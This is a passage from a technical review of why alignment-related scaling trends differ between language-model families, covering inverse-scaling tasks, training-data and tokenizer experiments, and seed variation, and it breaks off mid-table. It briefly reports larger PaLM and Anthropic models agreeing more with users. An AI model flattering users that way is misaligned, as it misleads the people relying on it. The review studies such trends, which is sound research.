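The 62B model helps distinguish between these explanations because its training compute was close to that of GPT-3 175B (290 × 10²¹ operations against 315 × 10²¹). If the PaLM sweep had stopped at 62B, the largest model would have done clearly worse than the smallest on nine of the eleven tasks. Hindsight Neglect would have looked flat, and only Repetitive Algebra would have improved. If each task had an even chance of showing a decline, nine or more would do so only about 3% of the time, but this assumes the tasks are independent, which they are not really, since the same four models were tested on all of them.

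Within roughly the range of compute that the contest covered, most of the trends carried over to PaLM. On five of the six U-shaped tasks, most of the recovery came between 62B and 540B. This suggests that the recovery was due more to scale than to model family, but nobody trained a GPT-3 or Gopher model with as much compute as PaLM 540B to check.

The argument depends heavily on the 1B model, which was trained on far less text than the other three. Without it, PaLM shows much less inverse scaling at any scale. From 8B to 540B, its performance improves on six tasks, gets worse on three and barely changes on two.

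### Why a score might fall and then rise

Wei and colleagues suggested that each task contains an easier distractor task, such as rounding to decimal places in Sig Figs. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task instead and get the question wrong, while the largest models can do the real task.

For a question with two options, this idea can be written as a formula. Let t be the share of items on which the model does the real task and d the share on which it does the distractor, with guesses on the rest. Then

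accuracy = t + ½ × (1 − t − d) = ½ + (t − d)/2

Accuracy falls below 50% whenever d is larger than t. On Sig Figs, PaLM scored 26.8% at 62B, which would mean that d exceeded t by 46 percentage points, and 59.9% at 540B, which would mean that t exceeded d by 20 points. A model family whose largest model is at the bottom of the U would appear to show plain inverse scaling.

Wei and colleagues called the idea speculative and did not test it. It fits Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect fairly well but fits Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens badly, because PaLM's smallest model scored 92.6% and 100% on the last two and so can't have been guessing.

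### Solved examples changed many of the trends

The four tasks on which larger PaLM models still did worse showed this pattern only with the original prompts. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, Redefine became roughly flat and the other three became U-shaped. When they wrote out the example's reasoning, so that the model would reason step by step before answering, accuracy on Into the Unknown rose with size, from 47.4% at 1B parameters to 83.4% at 540B.

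McKenzie and colleagues added solved examples to the prompts for the private families, which improved the trend on most tasks. But performance still got worse with size on Memo Trap in Anthropic's models, at least at the larger sizes, and on Redefine in Gopher. Solved examples can also help one family and hurt another. On Sig Figs, they seemed to harm every model McKenzie and colleagues tested, but a single example raised PaLM 540B from 59.9% to 74.2%.

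Tuning did not reliably prevent inverse scaling either. On Resisting Correction, inverse scaling was stronger in the tuned versions of GPT-3 and in the Anthropic models tuned on human feedback than in the base models. McKenzie and colleagues found this surprising because such tuning is meant to make models better at following instructions.

### GPT-4 and later models

GPT-4, released in 2023 after the contest, scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy had fallen across three GPT-3 sizes and GPT-3.5. OpenAI also shared results on five other tasks with the organizers. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on Into the Unknown. Its performance was mixed on Pattern Match Suppression, and it scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

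These scores don't strictly extend GPT-3's size trend, because McKenzie and colleagues did not know GPT-4's size or training compute and were unsure whether to count it in the same family. They also could not tell whether the version that scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect had been tuned on human feedback.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested the prize tasks on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The study varied the length of the reasoning instead of model size, and performance mostly stayed flat or improved as the reasoning got longer. On some of the study's new tasks, results again differed between model families. When simple counting questions were padded with irrelevant mathematics, Anthropic's Claude models became less accurate when told to reason for longer, while OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 stayed almost perfect.

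## Training data as a cause of disagreement

When a trend differed between model families, researchers often suspected the training data. McKenzie and colleagues suggested this explanation for Repetitive Algebra, and DeepMind suggested it for Gopher's rise on TruthfulQA. Testing it requires training models that differ only in their data, which few teams did. Their experiments show that changing the data can change a toxicity score about as much as going from the smallest to the largest model in a family. There is much less evidence that data changes the trend with size.

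### How data can change a level or a slope

A base model learns to imitate its training text, and larger models generally imitate it more closely. Suppose a perfect imitator of corpus D would score s_D on some test of behaviour. A model that had learned only crude facts about language, such as which words are common, would score s₀. If a model of size N has covered a share c(N) of the distance between the two, then

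**score(N) = s₀ + c(N) × (s_D − s₀)**

and moving from a small model to a large one changes the score by

[c(large) − c(small)] × (s_D − s₀)

If a corpus contains fewer swear words, even the smallest model will learn that, so s₀ and s_D both fall by about the same amount, and the line moves down but keeps its slope. Perhaps only larger models learn subtler patterns, such as the tendency of angry comments to attract angry replies. If so, a corpus with less of that pattern lowers s_D but leaves s₀ the same, which changes the slope.

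The slope can change sign. Suppose s₀ is 10, and c is 0.2 for the small model and 0.8 for the large one. If s_D is 20, the score rises with size from 12 to 18. If s_D is 10, it stays at 10, and if s_D is 5, it falls from 9 to 6. Three families trained on different data with the same recipe and tokenizer could therefore show a rise, no trend and a fall. The formula is a simplification and can't produce a U shape, for example, but it shows why a trend in models trained on one corpus need not appear in models trained on another.

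Comparing model families from two laboratories can't show whether training data caused their results to differ, because the recipe and tokenizer differ too. A ten-point gap might come entirely from the data, or five points might come from the data and five from the recipe, or the data might account for fifteen points, partly offset by the tokenizer. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, gave this as a reason for training their own models instead of comparing published ones. Only an experiment that changes nothing but the data can attribute the difference to it.

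### The mixtures of five families

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) listed the shares of training data by source for GPT-3, BLOOM and PaLM, and Rae and colleagues published the shares for Gopher. Zhang and colleagues named OPT's sources but didn't give their shares.

| Share of training text (%) | Web pages | Books | Forums, social media and dialogue | Code | Not English |
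|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 82 | 16 | None listed | None listed | 7 |
| Gopher | 58 | 27 | None listed | 3 | About 1 |
| OPT | Included | Included | Included, with Reddit comments | None listed | A small amount |
| BLOOM | 60 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 71 |
| PaLM | 28 | 13 | 50 | 5 | 22 |

Models marked "none listed" may still have trained on text from forums and similar sites. Social-media and question-answering sites are among the largest contributors to MassiveWeb, the web collection that makes up about half of Gopher's data, and GPT-3's web pages surely include some forums.

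Even so, the training data differs widely between models. Half of PaLM's text is conversation of some kind, compared with 5% of BLOOM's. Gopher has the largest known share of books. Tests in English match the language of most of GPT-3's and Gopher's training text, but less than a third of BLOOM's.

The developers also filtered web pages differently. OpenAI and Google used classifiers to keep pages that resembled reference text such as Wikipedia and books. DeepMind avoided such a classifier because it might favour some groups' ways of writing, and instead used simple rules about length and repetition, plus Google's SafeSearch filter for explicit pages. These differences affect toxicity, as the experiments below show.

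### What developers blamed on their data

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, and found that OPT was better at recognizing racist and sexist statements. With a few examples in the prompt and three possible labels, its F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.812, against davinci's 0.672. The researchers suggested that OpenAI's service might have added safety controls to davinci, and that OPT's training on a lot of "unmoderated social media discussions" could have helped it recognize abuse.

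OPT-175B also showed a slightly stronger preference for stereotypes than davinci on CrowS-Pairs, which pairs sentences that differ in whether they fit a stereotype. It scored 69.5 to davinci's 67.2, where higher means more biased, and did worse in seven of the nine categories. Zhang and colleagues again thought the training data was the likely reason.

Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require an OPT model trained without Reddit comments, which the study didn't include. The comparison also covers only one model size, so at best it explains a difference in level rather than in the trend with size.

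### DeepMind's model trained on C4

One of DeepMind's comparisons comes much closer to isolating the effect of training data. Rae and colleagues trained a 1.4B-parameter model only on C4, a public collection of English web pages, and compared it with the 1.4B Gopher model, which was trained on DeepMind's full mixture, MassiveText. The table shows toxicity probability, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts.

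| Toxicity probability (%) | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B trained on C4 | 12 | 37 | 87 |
| 1.4B trained on MassiveText | 19 | 44 | 91 |
| Range over Gopher's six sizes | 13 to 20 | 36 to 44 | 85 to 91 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 42 | 48 | 92 |

Switching the training data from MassiveText to C4 lowered the three toxicity scores by 7, 7 and 4 points. The most and least toxic Gopher sizes differed by 7, 8 and 6 points. Rae and colleagues concluded that the choice of dataset probably has a larger effect than scale, but these numbers better support an effect of about the same size. They also wrote that the C4 model was less toxic than every model trained on MassiveText, which is true only without a prompt. After non-toxic prompts, the 7.1B Gopher model scored one point lower than the C4 model, and after toxic prompts the 44M model scored two points lower.

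The experiment doesn't show which feature of C4 made the difference, but two could have lowered the scores. Longpre and colleagues note that the original C4 leaves out any page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. C4 also has no separate collection of books, and they found that books were the most profane source in the Pile.

GPT-2 is a much weaker comparison. Without a prompt, its toxicity probability was more than twice that of the Gopher model closest in size. Its training text was also more toxic: 4.3% of documents exceeded the usual toxicity cutoff of 0.5, compared with about 0.6% in MassiveText. But GPT-2 also has a different tokenizer and training recipe and a slightly different architecture, so the gap can't be attributed to the data alone.

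DeepMind trained the C4 model at only one size. Its results show that training data can change the level of toxicity, but measuring how toxicity changes with model size would require a second size.

### Removing one source at a time

Longpre and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments on the same question. They trained 28 models with 1.5B parameters, using the same tokenizer and settings but varying the data. For one set, they divided the Pile into nine kinds of source and trained a model with each kind left out in turn. The table shows five of the nine. "OpenWeb" consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

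| Training data | Data removed (%) | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts (%) | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts (%) | Change in combined toxicity score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pile | 0 | 88.9 | 45.4 | 0 |
| Without Wikipedia | 2.1 | 89.0 | 49.4 | +4.2 |
| Without books | 6.9 | 87.4 | 43.5 | −6.2 |
| Without OpenWeb | 6.9 | 88.0 | 42.1 | −5.2 |
| Without Common Crawl | 26.9 | 87.8 | 46.2 | −2.1 |
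| Without social text | 1.2 | 85.4 | 47.2 | +0.4 |

After non-toxic prompts, the scores range from 42.1% to 49.4%. That 7-point range is close to the 8-point difference between the most and least toxic Gopher sizes, even though each of these models still trained on at least 73% of the same data. The size of the effect doesn't match the amount of text removed. Removing Wikipedia, 2% of the data, raised the score by four points, while removing Common Crawl, more than a quarter of the data, raised it by less than one.

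The combined scores are less precise than they look. Each is the average percentage change over three tests, the third of which counts toxic statements about groups defined by gender, race or religion. On that test, the full-data model scored 4.6 ± 0.7 and the model without books scored 4.0 ± 0.8. About two thirds of the 6.2% improvement from removing books comes from this uncertain difference. Longpre and colleagues also trained each model only once, so some of the smaller changes in the table may be random variation between training runs.

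The last row is weak evidence against the idea that social-media text made OPT more familiar with abuse. The Pile's social category contains chat logs, subtitles, emails and posts from a technology news site. It is a poor substitute for a large collection of Reddit threads because it has no Reddit comments and makes up only about 1% of the data.

### Filters with opposite effects

The same team also filtered out training documents that the Perspective API had scored as toxic. This made the models write less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions.

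Filtering for quality had a more surprising effect. Longpre and colleagues found that it made models write more toxic text, even though they did better on most tasks. The filter was the classifier Google had used for PaLM, which favours pages resembling Wikipedia and books. Books are often profane as well as well written, which may be part of the reason. It can't be the whole reason, because removing the highest-quality pages instead also made the models more toxic.

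Google and OpenAI filtered their web pages with a quality classifier, and DeepMind did not. This routine cleaning step might have made PaLM and GPT-3 somewhat more toxic than they would otherwise have been, which affects how we compare the families. Readers would not notice the difference in a list of data sources, because filtered and unfiltered pages both appear as "web pages".

### An effect that grew with model size

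Most of these experiments used a single model size, but Longpre and colleagues also trained 20M-parameter models to study the age of the data. They made versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They trained models on each version, fine-tuned them on tasks with dated examples, such as identifying which newspaper had published an article, and tested them on examples from different years.

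Each year between the training data and the test lowered the scores of the 1.5B models by 0.41 points on average, and those of the 20M models by only 0.08. If the gap is three years, the larger model loses about 1.2 points and the smaller one about 0.2, which lowers the slope by about half a point per tenfold increase in size.

That change is small, and the tasks measure ability rather than alignment, but it shows that training data can alter the slope of a size trend. The larger models had probably learned details of their period that the smaller ones had missed. Two families trained on text from different years could therefore show slightly different size trends on the same old benchmark.

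### A bias trend that changed direction with the corpus

The most direct evidence on trends with model size comes from BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained BERT in four sizes, from 11M to 110M parameters, on three datasets: English Wikipedia, an English web crawl called CC-100, and the two combined. They fixed the order in which each model saw its text, so the order did not vary by chance.

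They measured gender bias with sentences such as "she is a nurse". For each of 28 occupations, they calculated

gap = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

where p is the pronoun's probability in a sentence that names the occupation and π is its probability with the occupation hidden. Dividing by π corrects for a general preference for "he" or "she". A gap far from zero in either direction means that the model links the occupation with one gender.

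In the other test, the models completed sentences about roughly 50 groups of people, such as Muslims or the elderly, and a classifier scored how negative the most likely words were.

| Training data | Gender gap as models grow | Negative words about groups as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Rises slightly | Generally rises, from the lowest level |
| CC-100 | Seems to fall | Generally rises, from the highest level |
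| Both | No consistent trend | Generally rises, from a level in between |

On the gender test, changing the training corpus was enough to make the trend with model size hold, reverse or disappear. If separate laboratories had trained these models as three families, a reader would have seen a different result in each family. On the other test, the corpus changed the level of the scores but not the direction of the trend.

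Ali and colleagues looked for causes in the training text. Wikipedia paired "professor" and "teacher" with male pronouns significantly more often than CC-100 did, which fits the rising gender gap, but most of the occupations they compared showed no significant difference. The evidence on negative language was stronger, because CC-100 was more negative about nearly all the groups.

The gender trends were slight, though, and the largest model was only ten times the size of the smallest. The researchers trained each model for just 8,000 steps and did not repeat the runs with other seeds, so an unusual run at one size might have distorted a trend. BERT is also trained differently from GPT-style models. The experiment shows that a corpus can plausibly reverse a bias trend, but not how often this happens in larger models.

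On a related task, the trend with model size ran in the same direction for every training corpus once the models were tuned. After Ali and colleagues trained them all to detect toxic comments, larger models mislabelled harmless sentences about the groups as toxic less often than smaller ones did.

### Twenty-five corpora at fourteen sizes

Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, the largest set here, using 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4M to 1B parameters and three seeds. Each corpus is a public collection or a variation on one, such as a version with its code removed or with stricter quality filtering. They measured accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

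Researchers tested whether results from small models could be used to identify the best corpus for a large one. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that gave better results at a small size also did so at 1B parameters, averaged over three seeds. At 150M parameters, the better corpus was the same as at 1B for about 80% of pairs.

If the choice of corpus changed only the level of scores and not the slope, the lines of score against model size would be parallel, and the corpora would keep the same order at every size, apart from noise. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and for about 60 of them the order at 150M differed from the order at 1B. Unless noise explains every case, some of those lines must have crossed. Magnusson and colleagues often saw lines cross but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. For some corpora, scores at 1B varied between seeds with a standard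 deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks.

Two lines with quite different slopes can keep the same order over this range, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that the slopes were nearly equal. The team tried eight ways of fitting a curve to several small models and extending it to 1B, but none predicted the winner more efficiently than comparing the corpora at one small size. Small sweeps seem to give a better idea of which corpus is ahead than of how fast each corpus's scores rise with model size.

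The reliability of the rankings also depended on the benchmark. Very small models were enough to rank the corpora on one set of easy science questions, but on a set of yes/no reading questions, no model size below the 1B target gave rankings much better than chance.

These tests all measure ability, so the 80% figure can't be applied to toxicity or truthfulness. The 25 corpora include a large mixture called Dolma, both with and without its Reddit text. Because the team released its models, researchers could test both sets of Dolma models for toxicity at all 14 sizes without any new training. The results would show whether social-media text changes the level of toxicity, how toxicity changes with model size, or both.

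### How much of the disagreement data can explain

Training data can explain much of the difference in toxicity levels. At about 1.4B parameters, NVIDIA's model scored seven points higher for toxicity than Gopher's after non-toxic prompts. Training Gopher's model on C4 instead changed its score by the same amount, so data could have produced the whole gap, although differences in sampling and scoring may also have contributed.

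The disagreement over toxicity slopes is harder to attribute to data. Toxicity rose with size in Anthropic's models and stayed almost flat in NVIDIA's, but none of the controlled experiments above measured toxicity in GPT-style models at several sizes on several corpora. The closest evidence is the BERT test of negative language, where the trend was upward on all three datasets. This makes it somewhat less likely that data alone explains NVIDIA's almost flat trend. The share of books doesn't obviously explain why Anthropic's trend was steadier than Gopher's, since both mixtures were about 30% books.

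Training data is a stronger candidate for explaining the disagreement about social bias. The trends in Gopher, GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM ranged from a slight rise to no clear direction, and BERT's gender results varied at least that much when only the corpus changed. Differences in data are therefore enough to explain the disagreement, though different bias tests could also have produced it.

None of these experiments measured truthfulness or sycophancy, so DeepMind's explanation for Gopher's rise on TruthfulQA remains untested. The large share of conversation in PaLM's training data might not explain its growing agreement with users, because agreement also grew in Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's earlier research models had trained mostly on filtered web pages and books.

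## Tokenizers and the scoring of answers

The six families differ in their tokenizers as well as their data, although GPT-3 and OPT share a tokenizer. Controlled experiments show that the tokenizer can change a model's scores, especially in arithmetic, but they don't show that it changed any of the alignment trends of 2021 and 2022.

### How a tokenizer cuts text

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. A program starts with a large body of text and a vocabulary of single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer then splits new text by making the same joins in the same order. Common words usually become one token and rare words become several.

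Developers also set rules about which characters can be joined in a token. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps letters and digits apart, so "H2" can never be one token, while BLOOM's has no such rule. PaLM's tokenizer splits every number into single digits, and GPT-4's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three, starting from the left.

| Text | Tokenizer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| H2SO4 is an acid | GPT-2 (also used by GPT-3 and OPT) | H / 2 / SO / 4 / is / an / acid |
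| H2SO4 is an acid | BLOOM | H2 / SO4 / is / an / acid |
| 8302080 | GPT-4 | 830 / 208 / 0 |
| 8302080 | PaLM | 8 / 3 / 0 / 2 / 0 / 8 / 0 |

The token splits of the chemical formula come from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), and the rules for numbers come from *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024). GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla have no special rule for splitting long numbers, so the splits are irregular. In GPT-3, for example, 710 may be a single token when 711 is not.

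### How a fixed tokenizer can affect a trend

Every model in a family uses the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't create a size trend on its own. It can only do so in combination with something that changes with size. Let s(N) be the score that a model of size N would get with an ideal tokenizer, and k(N) the number of points that its actual tokenizer costs it:

**score(N) = s(N) − k(N)**

If a tokenizer lowers scores by the same amount at every model size, it changes the level of the scores but not the slope. If it lowers them by 10 points at 1B parameters and by 2 points at 100B, it raises the slope by 4 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

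This could happen because the way the tokenizer splits text makes a task hard for small models but not for large ones. The tokenizer could also change what a test measures, for example if a score partly depends on how many tokens each answer contains.

### Multiple-choice answers of different lengths

A common way to score a multiple-choice question is to add up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and pick the answer with the highest total:

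S = log p(t₁ | question) + log p(t₂ | question, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each extra token adds a zero or negative term to an answer's log-probability. An ideal predictor would still score the answer correctly, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole answer. A weak model may predict the later tokens badly and so give too low a score to an answer split into many tokens.

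In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) studied the extreme case of an untrained model, which gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, 1/V. An answer of n tokens then scores −n log V, so the answer with the fewest tokens scores highest.

If the options are CH4 and H2SO4, GPT-2's tokenizer splits them into two and four tokens respectively, while BLOOM's splits each into two. The table shows what an untrained model would score under the simple sum and three common corrections.

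| Scoring rule | GPT-2 tokenizer: CH4, H2SO4 | BLOOM tokenizer: CH4, H2SO4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (S) | −21.6, −43.3 | −24.9, −24.9 |
| S divided by number of tokens | −10.8, −10.8 | −12.4, −12.4 |
| S divided by number of characters | −7.2, −8.7 | −8.3, −5.0 |
| S minus the answer's log-probability without the question | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under the simple sum, CH4 scores highest for the model with GPT-2's tokenizer, while the answers tie for the model with BLOOM's. Dividing by the number of characters makes the comparison worse in this example, because the two models now give different answers the top score even though neither has learned any chemistry.

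The other two rules produce ties here but have their own problems. A per-token average depends on how the tokenizer splits the answer. According to EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, GPT-3's developers used this average on most tasks, but EleutherAI's testing software doesn't report it because the software's scores are meant to be independent of tokenization. The software divides by bytes instead, which for plain English text is the same as dividing by characters. Subtracting the unconditional log-probability measures how much the question raised the probability of the answer. This removes the advantage of answers that are likely in any context, but it can also favour a rare answer that the question made only slightly more likely.

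A bias toward short answers changes a benchmark score only if right and wrong answers tend to differ in length. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested 81 vocabularies, from 256 tokens to about a million, and the accuracy of untrained models on answer texts changed by at most a few points.

Even so, the bias could affect a size trend, because weak models are the most vulnerable to it. Let b be the share of questions that a model decides by answer length, r its accuracy on those questions, and a its accuracy on the rest:

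accuracy = (1 − b) × a + b × r

Suppose a small model picks the answer with fewer tokens on 40% of questions, whether or not it is right, and a large model does so on 10%. On the remaining questions, both are right half the time. If the right answer has fewer tokens 70% of the time, accuracy falls from 58% in the small model to 52% in the large one. If another tokenizer lowers that 70% to 30%, accuracy rises from 42% to 48%. Real tokenizers are unlikely to differ this much on English answers, but the example shows how a change of tokenizer could reverse a trend.

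Results from trained models are somewhat reassuring for tests scored by accuracy. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the log-probability of the right answer into parts, including how likely the model is to give any of the listed options and how likely it is to choose the right one among them. Only the second affects accuracy, and in 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the first. Tokenizer differences affect tests scored by the loss on the right answer more, because that loss includes both parts. Prompt Injection was the only winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize scored this way, so its scores are the hardest to compare between model families.

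Answer length can't explain all of Gopher's rise on TruthfulQA, because accuracy also rose when the model only had to choose a letter.

Other details of scoring also affect results. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that different implementations of MMLU gave the same models very different scores and changed their ranking.

### Generated text with a token limit

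Gopher's toxicity test allowed continuations of up to 100 tokens, but the number of words in 100 tokens depends on the tokenizer. In Altıntaş and colleagues' sample of English text, GPT-2's tokenizer used 1.30 tokens per word, BLOOM's 1.31 and Gemma 2's 1.14. At those rates, 100 tokens would be about 77 words with GPT-2's tokenizer, 76 with BLOOM's and 88 with Gemma 2's.

Longer texts have more chances to include something toxic. As a rough model, suppose each word has a probability h of making the text toxic, independently of the others. A text of W words is then toxic with probability

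q = 1 − (1 − h)^W

If h is 0.10% in a small model and 0.12% in a large one, q rises from 7.4% to 8.8% with 77 words, an increase of 1.4 points. With 88 words, it rises by 1.6 points. The tokenizer makes the trend slightly steeper but doesn't reverse it.

The token limit matters much more. Anthropic and NVIDIA used 20 tokens, or about 15 words with GPT-2's tokenizer, and at that length the same two models would differ by only 0.3 points. The real effect could be smaller or even reversed, because a classifier scores the whole text and a long harmless passage may dilute a toxic phrase. For English text, matching the token limits would remove most of the difference in length, and matching word or character counts would remove nearly all of it.

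### Numbers and spelling

Arithmetic provides the clearest evidence that a tokenizer can affect scores. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 addition problems such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The tokenizer normally splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so the first number becomes 830 / 208 / 0 and the answer becomes 118 / 315 / 36, and the groups don't line up. Adding commas, as in 8,302,080, makes them line up from the right.

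| Accuracy on additions (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cut, from the left | 75.6 | 84.4 |
| Commas, cut from the right | 97.8 | 98.9 |

Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas, so familiarity with commas doesn't explain the gain. Putting separators at the usual left-to-right splits didn't help, so the extra tokens don't explain it either. In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy with the usual splits dropped to about 8% when the answer had more digits than either number being added.

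Accuracy was lower with the usual tokenization than with commas, by 22 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for GPT-4, which is presumably the larger model. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, accuracy rose by 9 points with the usual tokenization and by only 1 with commas. The difference between those two trends is uncertain because the test had just 90 problems and scores near 100% have little room to rise. In both models, though, the benefit of commas is far too large to be noise.

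*Tokenization counts* compares finished models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Number Cookbook*, instead trained models from scratch with tokens of up to one, two or three digits. At 0.9B parameters, one-digit tokens worked best on addition and multiplication, and three-digit tokens did badly. The models with longer tokens improved as they grew to 3B parameters, but at best caught up with the one-digit models. This is direct evidence that a tokenizer can make a task especially hard for small models. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) also found that small models trained from scratch did better with single digits than with ordinary multi-digit tokens.

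*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers an explanation. To answer 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens must produce 578 in one step, whereas a model with one-digit tokens works out one digit at a time.

Spelling raises a similar problem because models receive tokens rather than letters. In GPT-2's vocabulary "doctor" is one token, but the misspelling "doctro" becomes "doct" and "ro", so a small change to the letters gives the model quite different input. Singh and Strouse cite earlier evidence that larger models handle such spelling problems better. This could matter for Resisting Correction, the Inverse Scaling Prize task in which a model must copy a sentence without fixing its mistake. Gopher's BIG-bench results don't show how much such problems affected the Gopher models, because Rae and colleagues left out the tasks that test tokenization.

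### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training*, trained a 2.6B model with each of 24 tokenizers, half of them for English alone. The English models' average scores on ordinary language tasks ranged only from about 48.7% to 50.8%. Scores varied more on single tasks, such as from 50% to 59% on a set of easy science questions. Some of these gaps may be random variation between training runs, since the study trained only one model per tokenizer. The study also can't measure how scores change with model size, because all the models were the same size.

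Altıntaş and colleagues controlled for more of the differences. They trained 14 models of about 1B parameters with existing tokenizers, including GPT-2's and BLOOM's, and gave the same starting weights to tokens that several vocabularies shared. But they fixed the number of training tokens, so models whose tokenizers pack more text into each token were trained on more text, with amounts ranging from 100 to 477 gigabytes.

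They then asked simple questions with changes such as typos, missing accents and unusual symbols, and measured how much of its original accuracy each model lost. The average loss was 25% with GPT-2's tokenizer and 22% with BLOOM's, and ranged from 17% to 27% across all 14. The gap between GPT-2's and BLOOM's is weak evidence of a real difference, because three models with the same tokenizer but different starting weights ranged from 24% to 27%.

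The researchers also trained models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer at three sizes. The average loss shrank only a little with size, from 26% at 300M and 1B parameters to 22% at 7B, but on English text with typos and similar noise it fell from 20% to 9%. Testing whether the choice of tokenizer affects how the loss changes with size would require models trained with a second tokenizer at the same three sizes.

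None of these experiments measured truthfulness, toxicity, social bias or sycophancy, so they don't show that a tokenizer changed any of the 2021–2022 alignment trends. A direct test would be to train two model families on the same data with different tokenizers and run one of the original sweeps on both.

### Families that share a tokenizer

Comparing existing families gives some indirect evidence about the tokenizer's effect. On Repetitive Algebra and Sig Figs, the two number tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, GPT-3 got worse with size but OPT showed no clear decline. The two families use the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't explain the difference between them on either task. PaLM's single-digit tokens may have helped it on both tasks, but its data and training also differed from the other families'.

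GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J all split text in essentially the same way, so their declines on TruthfulQA don't test whether the trend holds with a different tokenizer. This makes the agreement between the families slightly less impressive. But Anthropic's base models, which use a different tokenizer, also showed the decline, so the trend doesn't depend on GPT-2's tokenizer.

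## Variation between training runs that differ only in their seed

Two models with the same size, data, tokenizer and recipe can get different scores if their seeds differ. When researchers repeated training with new seeds, some benchmark scores changed by several points, and one measure of gender bias changed by far more. Most of their evidence comes from models with about 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

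### What a seed controls

A new seed changes the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. It can also change the training examples themselves. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) note that their software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so each seed cuts and combines the same text differently.

The starting weights and the data order both affect how a trained model turns out. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, kept the data order fixed and changed only the starting weights, and benchmark scores still varied a lot. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, averaged the outputs of several models, which helps only if the models have learned different things. Varying either the starting weights or the data order alone gave most of the benefit of averaging.

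Using the same seed for every model in a size sweep doesn't remove seed variation, because each model is still a separate random draw. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the starting weights a seed produces for a small network have no meaningful relation to those it produces for a larger one.

### One run per size, and what the error bars leave out

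Nobody repeated the large runs of 2021 and 2022, probably because of the cost. One run of BERT, a small model by the standards of those years, took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's processors, or about 1,700 processor-hours. BLOOM's largest model took about a million processor-hours on different hardware. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) ran each experiment only once, citing cost, even though their models had 8B parameters or fewer.

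A team with one run per size can calculate an error bar from the spread across test questions, prompts or sampled continuations, but that error bar can't include the effect of the seed because there is no second run to compare. This limit applies to the main sweeps of GPT-3, Gopher, OPT, BLOOM, PaLM and Anthropic's models. For example, the large standard deviations that Askell and colleagues found for maximum toxicity can't include variation between runs.

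### Gender bias in 25 copies of BERT

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained the standard BERT model 25 times with different seeds. They tested the resulting models on Winogender, the pronoun test that DeepMind used on Gopher, but scored bias differently. They measured how strongly each model linked each of 60 occupations with one gender, and calculated the correlation r between those scores and the gender balance of those occupations in US labour statistics. A high r means the model's guesses follow real-world gender differences between jobs.

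Accuracy hardly varied between seeds, at 62.6% ± 1.2%, but r ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher could therefore have reported almost no gender bias or a lot of it, depending on which of these models they tested. Part of the spread came from a small classifier that had to be trained on top of BERT for this test, but BERT's own seed also contributed a lot.

The team then trained all 25 models a little further on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average r fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Comparing each model before and after this training cancelled out most of the variation between seeds, so the fall was clearly significant (p = 0.001). Comparing one treated model with an untreated model from a different seed could easily have shown a rise.

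Sellam and colleagues' next comparison is closer to a size sweep because its models are not paired in this way. They trained another 25 models from scratch on the swapped text, and the average r of these models was 0.06 lower than that of the models with a little extra training. To test whether this difference could be due to chance, they used a bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by resampling its data. They drew models at random from each set, allowing repeats, drew occupations the same way, and recalculated the difference, doing this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of those repetitions in which the models trained from scratch had the higher average r.

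| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
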